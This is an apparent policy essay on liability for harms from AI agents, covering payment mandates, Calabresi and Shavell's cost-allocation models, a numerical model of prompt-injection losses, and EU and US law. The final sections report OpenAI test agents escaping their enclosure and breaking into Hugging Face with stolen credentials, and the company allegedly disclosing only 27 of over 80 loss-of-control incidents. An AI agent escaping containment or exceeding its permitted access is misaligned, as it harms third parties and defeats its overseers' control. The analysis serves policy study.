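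Chargeflow found no rule that makes the company operating an agent pay for the agent's mistakes. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that American Express has volunteered to cover wrong purchases by agents registered on its network. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can make this promise without persuading thousands of banks. Shops can also set terms. Amazon, for example, told customers that unauthorised agents breached its conditions of use, but such a ban doesn't settle who pays for a wrong order.

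### What a signature would prove

A signed mandate would help the nurse recover the money for the $140 shoes, because the order exceeded her limit. It would count against her if the agent bought the poor pair for $95, since that order met every condition she had signed. The payment processor Worldpay expects some customers to claim falsely that an agent "went rogue", and shops need a record of the instructions, such as a mandate, to challenge that claim.

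The law firm FBT Gibbons calls the general problem "misauthorized commerce", to distinguish it from ordinary theft, where the customer delegated nothing. The debate still relies mainly on invented cases like Luitel's shirt. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerned an agent's access to the shop, not a purchase that went wrong. Chargeflow describes the American rule on a credit card user's apparent authority as untested for AI agents.

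Card networks could extend the chip rule's approach to mandates. The shop would bear the loss if it accepted a $140 order with a $100 mandate, and the bank would bear it if it approved the payment without checking the mandate. 3D Secure, in which the customer provides extra proof of identity such as a one-time password, is a precedent for online payments. Hayashi explains that when a shop uses it, liability for fraud moves from the shop to the bank. 3D Secure is common in Britain, Australia and the European Union but much less so in the United States.

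Such a rule would cover skipped checks but not the $95 shoes, where the shop and the bank did everything correctly. Those losses would also be hard to count. Gerdes and colleagues' measure of fraud excludes accidental payments caused by computer glitches and payments that an account holder authorises after being deceived. It would therefore also exclude the baker's payment on the plumber's forged invoice. If she paid by bank transfer, she couldn't seek a refund through a card network's chargeback process.

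## Who pays and who can prevent harm most cheaply

Card networks can reassign fraud losses by contract, but nobody can reassign the cost of most other safeguards this way. Whoever controls the software, key or web page that needs changing therefore pays for the change. They may gain little from it, and someone else might have been able to prevent the same harm for less.

### The eight cases side by side

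| Case | Who acts | Who pays | Who benefits | Strength of the assurance | Those who take no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | A few developers | Developers, and honest users whose requests the filters block | All users of the model | Low average failure, no guarantee | Users of weaker models stay exposed |
| Controls in agent software | Each agent builder | The builder, and users who lose functions | That builder's users | Firm for rules the software can check | Other agents depend on their models |
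| Narrow credentials | Services, and whoever sets the permissions | The same parties | Account holders | Firm limit on what a key can do, none on misuse within it | Agents use broad keys or a logged-in browser |
| Accessibility | Millions of site owners | Site owners | Disabled people first, then other visitors and agents | Easier use, little added safety | Disabled visitors lose access; some owners face lawsuits |
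| Robots.txt | Site owners ask, crawler operators comply | Mostly operators that comply | Site owners | Voluntary | Crawlers that ignore it still get the pages |
| Machine-readable labels | Sites or browsers write them, others read them | Writers, and readers who act on them | Readers, if the labels are true | Weak without checks or penalties | Programs have to interpret the page |
| WebMCP | Browser makers and each site's developers | Mostly the sites | Agent users, agent companies, shops that win orders | Fewer mistakes, little protection from attackers | Agents click through the ordinary page |
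| Payment rules and mandates | Card networks, banks and shops | Banks and shops, sometimes customers | Customers, and whoever would have borne the loss | Exact on price and shop, none on a manipulated choice | They have less proof in a dispute |

Safeguards have spread most easily when a few companies, such as AI developers or card networks, could put them in place for everyone else. Accessibility and WebMCP require work on each site by owners who get only part of the benefit. The strongest assurances also tend to be the narrowest. For example, using a key that can't delete a database doesn't protect the customer's email.

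### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the expected loss is $100, that party will spend $10 to prevent the accident, but not $1,000. Accepting the loss in the second case is also cheaper for society.

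For the baker's forged invoice, the least-cost avoider is probably a bank. If banks share the names on accounts, her bank can automatically check whether the receiving account is in the plumber's name. The baker would have to ring each supplier, which would take 20 hours a year at five minutes a call and 20 bills a month. The model could not make this check from the email alone, however much it was trained.

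Who can prevent harm most cheaply depends on the harm. The model's developer is the best candidate to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in emails, because one round of training helps every customer. The agent builder can most cheaply add a confirmation step before any payment to a new account, because its software already handles the order. Only a site's owner can cheaply offer an undo period or an access token that only allows bookings. The user is best placed to check details that only she knows, such as her shoe size, but is badly placed to judge how well a model resists attack.

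Courts will often be unsure who the least-cost avoider is. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that the loss should then fall on the party that can most easily pay the least-cost avoider to act. An AI developer could pay five large banks to build a payee check for agents. The baker couldn't, and ten thousand unconnected shops would struggle to organise a joint payment. This is a good argument for making developers and large agent builders bear the loss even where someone else could prevent the harm more cheaply.

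### When two parties can both take care

If two parties can each reduce a harm, making only one of them responsible for avoiding it loses the precautions the other could take. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and his reasoning also applies to an agent and a shop.

Suppose hijacked agents would cost a shop $1,000 a year. The agent's builder can spend $100 on a confirmation step that alone would cut the expected loss to $400. The shop can spend $150 on a cancellation period that alone would cut it to $500. Both safeguards together would cut it to $100. Each party does whatever costs it least under the rule that decides who pays for losses.

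| Rule | Builder spends | Shop spends | Remaining loss | Who bears it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder never pays | $0 | $150 | $500 | Shop | $650 |
| The builder always pays | $100 | $0 | $400 | Builder | $500 |
| The builder pays only if it left out its safeguard | $100 | $150 | $100 | Shop | $350 |
| The builder pays unless the shop left out its safeguard | $100 | $150 | $100 | Builder | $350 |

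The builder can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and making it always pay is better than never making it pay. But if the builder always pays, the shop always gets its money back and has no reason to add a cancellation period. The two rules that take account of safeguards both reduce the total to $350 and differ only in who bears the last $100.

Those two rules require a court to decide which safeguards a careful company would have had. That was easy for chip terminals, but there is no agreed standard for protection against prompt injection.

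Shavell also considered how much people engage in an activity, not only how carefully they do it. A builder that pays nothing once it has added the confirmation step can release a million more agents without counting the harm the step doesn't prevent, but if it bears the remaining loss, it has to count that harm for every agent. The number of agents is growing much faster than the number of shops, which favours making the builder bear the last $100.

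### Cash machines and anti-virus software

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that she was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson concluded that problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system doesn't suffer when it fails.

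*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that the bank also warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. By Anderson's reasoning, this warning leaves the bank with less reason to build a safe way for agents to access accounts. The block protects accounts at little cost to the bank, but customers who wanted an agent's help lose it.

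The South Korean journalist 김 (2026) reports in *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'*, citing Axios, that large American banks are looking for ways to let customers use outside AI services without handing over a password. One option is read-only access, which would let an agent see balances and transactions but not move money.

Anderson's second example came from the economist Hal Varian. In 2000, attackers took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that someone might spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect herself, but would hardly spend $1 to stop her computer from attacking Amazon. The owner of a review site has the same weak incentive today to search reviews for planted instructions, because the owner would pay for the search while the instructions harm strangers whose agents read them.

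Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attacks came from, since they could supply protective software or press their customers to install it. Website builders and hosting companies could have the same role for agents, since they control the software behind many sites.

Buyers can't easily reward good security either. Anderson used the standard example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, in which only the sellers know which are which. Nobody will pay $3,000 for a car that may be bad, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. A builder that spends heavily on a secure agent has the same problem if the baker can't tell it from a cheap one. Published attack success rates help a little, though a single model can have several very different scores.

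Even a company with every reason to find its own faults will miss some. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. Anderson calculated that a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000, and so has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug, but his figures actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance. One solution he proposed was to make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely, as a reference monitor should be. He doubted that software companies would do this, because strict security makes a platform harder for other developers to build on, and the companies need those developers.

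### A rough model of yearly harm

A simple formula shows how the two sides of the debate compare. It uses five quantities.

- *A* is the number of attacks on agents in a year.
- *f* is the model failure rate, the share of attacks that fool the model.
- *c* is coverage, the share of attacks aimed at services that have a safeguard.
- *e* is effectiveness, the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard stops.
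- *L* is the average loss from a successful attack.

Yearly harm is then *A* × *f* × (1 − *c* × *e*) × *L*. With 1,000,000 attacks, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 30 per cent coverage, 90 per cent effectiveness and a loss of $500, the model fails against 1,000 attacks. Safeguards stop 270 of them, and the other 730 cost $365,000.

Halving the model failure rate cuts the harm to $182,500. Doubling coverage to 60 per cent cuts it to $230,000, and coverage would have to reach about 71 per cent to match the better model. Both improvements together cut the harm to $115,000, so each prevents less harm once the other is in place. These figures are invented, and the failure rate is close to the best that any developer has published for fixed attacks. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, every amount would be 100 times larger.

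The formula leaves out the cost of the improvements. If the attacks are spread evenly over a million shops, doubling coverage requires another 300,000 owners to act, and the $135,000 they save comes to 45 cents each. Few changes to a website cost so little. If five banks accounted for the same share of attacks as those 300,000 shops, each could spend $27,000 before the safeguard cost more than it saved. Safeguards in the environment are therefore most likely to be worth their cost at services that handle a large share of what agents do or face large losses.

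### When attackers move

The calculation assumes that safeguards don't affect which services attackers target. If attackers can see which services are protected, they may switch to unprotected ones. If a share *m* of the attacks on protected services moves this way, the coverage term falls from *c* to *c* × (1 − *m*).

| Share of those attacks that moves | Harm at the start | After halving model failure | After doubling coverage |
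|---|---|---|---|
| None | $365,000 | $182,500 | $230,000 |
| Half | $432,500 | $216,250 | $365,000 |
| All | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

If every attack moves to an unprotected shop, doubling coverage does not reduce total losses, and it makes the owners who remain unprotected worse off. When coverage rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the same million attacks fall on 400,000 unprotected shops instead of 700,000, so the average loss at each rises by 75 per cent.

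Few real attackers could switch targets so freely. Someone who wants money from a bank account has to attack an agent with access to one, and an agent with access only to a blog would be no use to them. The evidence on whether the chip card rule pushed fraud online is also mixed.

Attackers also can't avoid a safeguard they can't see. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in a 1998 study that Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars, reduced car theft generally because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. Owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the benefit. A bank that quietly limits what agents can do might protect other banks' customers in the same way, but it too would get only part of the benefit.

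Attackers can move between models as well. The formula's failure rate is an average across models, so halving it means improving every model that agents use. Suppose two models each run half of all agents and fail 0.1 per cent of the time. If one developer halves its model's failure rate, the average falls to 0.075 per cent, but attackers who concentrate on the other model still succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. Emails also cost almost nothing to send, so attackers might respond to better models by sending twice as many.

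### One failure shared by millions

Average harm doesn't show how likely a disaster is. If the million attacks succeed or fail independently, the model fails about 1,000 times every year, give or take a few dozen. But copies of the same model tend to fail together. Suppose an attacker sends the same message a million times, and it fools either every copy or none. The expected harm is still $365,000 a year, but it now comes from a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $365 million and a 99.9 per cent chance of losing nothing.

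The real case is probably somewhere in between. If 100 different messages are each sent to 10,000 people, the chance that at least one works in a given year is almost 10 per cent, and each one that works costs $3.65 million.

Halving the model failure rate through training makes the worst year's $365 million loss half as likely but no smaller, while doubling the coverage of safeguards reduces the loss to $230 million but leaves it just as likely. Spending limits are especially useful in such a year because they cap each customer's loss even when the model fails for everyone.

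Liability works poorly against losses of this size. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company can't lose more than it owns. An agent builder with $10 million in assets will plan for a $365 million loss as if it were a $10 million one, unless the law makes it carry insurance. Its customers would bear most of the rest.

Safeguards in the environment can fail together too. If thousands of sites install the same plug-in to check agents' orders, one flaw in it exposes them all. A model and a safeguard can also fail on the same attacks, as when a forged invoice gets past both the model and a check on the number of digits in the account number. If safeguards stopped only half of the attacks that got past the model, instead of 90 per cent, the original harm would be $425,000.

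### Owners who never asked for agents

The flour wholesaler built his website for bakers. When bakers send AI agents instead, he can write WebMCP tools for them, block them, or do nothing and deal with their mistaken orders. All three cost him money, while the companies that sell the agents collect subscription fees. Even if he could prevent a mistaken order more cheaply than anyone else, that doesn't mean he should pay to prevent it.

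One party can add a safeguard while another pays for it. Agent companies could fund safeguards in the free shop software that small businesses use, or compensate shops for orders their agents got wrong. Lawmakers can also exempt the smallest firms, as the European Accessibility Act does for some service providers. An exemption spares the wholesaler the expense but leaves his site unprotected, and if attackers move from protected sites to unprotected ones, they will target his more.

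Agents can also harm people who don't use them. 김 reports one economist's warning that agents might all move their users' deposits to accounts that pay more interest, causing a bank run. The run would also affect depositors who have never used an agent. Smaller harms are more likely, such as extra identity checks for every customer, or higher prices at shops that have to cover disputed orders.

The firms that write the standards gain power from them. Anderson's example was Microsoft Passport, which let people use one login across many sites and already had 40 million users. He called it less a security product than a "play for control". Microsoft could collect data about people's shopping across all the participating sites, which at first had to run its server software. Passport also kept every user's card details in one place, which made a huge target for attackers.

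WebMCP and AP2 are more open than Passport was, because other companies can read the specifications and build their own versions. But Google helps write both standards, makes the most popular browser and sells an agent. A small shop can comment on a draft only if someone there has time to read it. Regulators could reasonably ask whether a shop that declines to adopt a standard can still reach its customers.

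Supporters of changing the environment can fairly answer some of these complaints by pointing out that secure, well-organised services also help people. A payee check protects a pensioner who is talking to a fraudster on the phone. An undo period lets a tired programmer restore a database deleted by mistake, and clear labels on a form help a blind customer order flour. If a cancellation period saves the wholesaler $20 a year on bakers' own mistakes, it may be worth having even if it saves only 45 cents more on mistakes by agents.

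The reply is much weaker for changes that only agents notice. A person booking a table doesn't benefit from a WebMCP tool she never sees, unless writing it leads the restaurant to fix its ordinary form. Some safeguards, such as CAPTCHAs, make sites harder for people to use. Site owners have the strongest reason to pay for protections that their human customers would want anyway, and agent companies should expect to pay for more of the rest.

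### Product liability in Europe

The EU is about to place more of the burden on software makers and sellers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

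The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only when a person rather than a company suffers it. If the baker lived in Germany and a defect in her agent caused the harm, the results would be as follows.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent drops a note about a nut allergy, and a customer falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| It deletes her family photographs, and she has no backup | Yes, as loss of private data |
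| It deletes her order book | No, because the data is for business |
| It pays a forged invoice | No, because she loses only money |
| It forwards her bank statements to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |

The directive therefore does not cover the losses that people most often fear from an agent, stolen money and leaked data, so she would have to rely on payment law, contracts or data protection law. The directive would not cover the PocketOS deletion either.

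For the damage it does cover, the directive is strict. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, or make an unsafe product safe by printing a warning. If the product had a security weakness that made it less safe than the public is entitled to expect, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. The victim's carelessness can reduce that amount, for example if she failed to install an update. When a case is too technical for her to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once she shows that this was likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

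If a defective model made the agent defective, the person harmed could claim the full amount from either the agent's builder or the model's developer, who could then dispute how to divide it. The developer can escape liability by proving that the builder's design or instructions caused the defect. Both therefore have a reason to specify in their contracts which safeguards each will add.

Courts still have to decide when an agent that an outsider can hijack counts as defective, including whether the public is entitled to expect more than a model that resists 99 attacks in 100. Under the directive, a better product on the market doesn't by itself make the others defective, so a developer whose model does worse on Gray Swan's benchmark isn't liable for that reason alone. A company can also defend itself by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.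 That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which researchers have described in detail for years.

In Shavell's terms, this is close to the rule under which the builder pays unless the victim was careless. But it does little to make websites more careful. A review site's failure to remove a planted instruction doesn't reduce the builder's liability. The directive also gives the builder no claim against an ordinary site owner, although national law might.

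National parliaments have to turn the directive into their own law, and not all of them are ready. Germany's version takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A related EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, gives companies less time to report a weakness. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that since 11 September, makers of digital products have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours.

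The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker everyone expects to pay. She wants the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

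Van Sparrentak's point about testing matters because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a company sells a product or puts it into service. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, and their victim was a company.

### Disclosure laws and a lawsuit in the United States

American laws on the most capable AI models mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Neither law gives the baker a new right to compensation for her £480 loss.

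California is using older laws against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

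California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants court orders that would force the company to change how it works. These remedies could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties.

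In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it is a poor defence by the standards of Calabresi or Anderson. Hugging Face could have secured its servers better, since the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI chose to run the test, built the enclosure that failed, and could have stopped the agents at any time if it had been watching closely enough. Without liability, OpenAI could leave Hugging Face to bear much of the cost of OpenAI's mistake.
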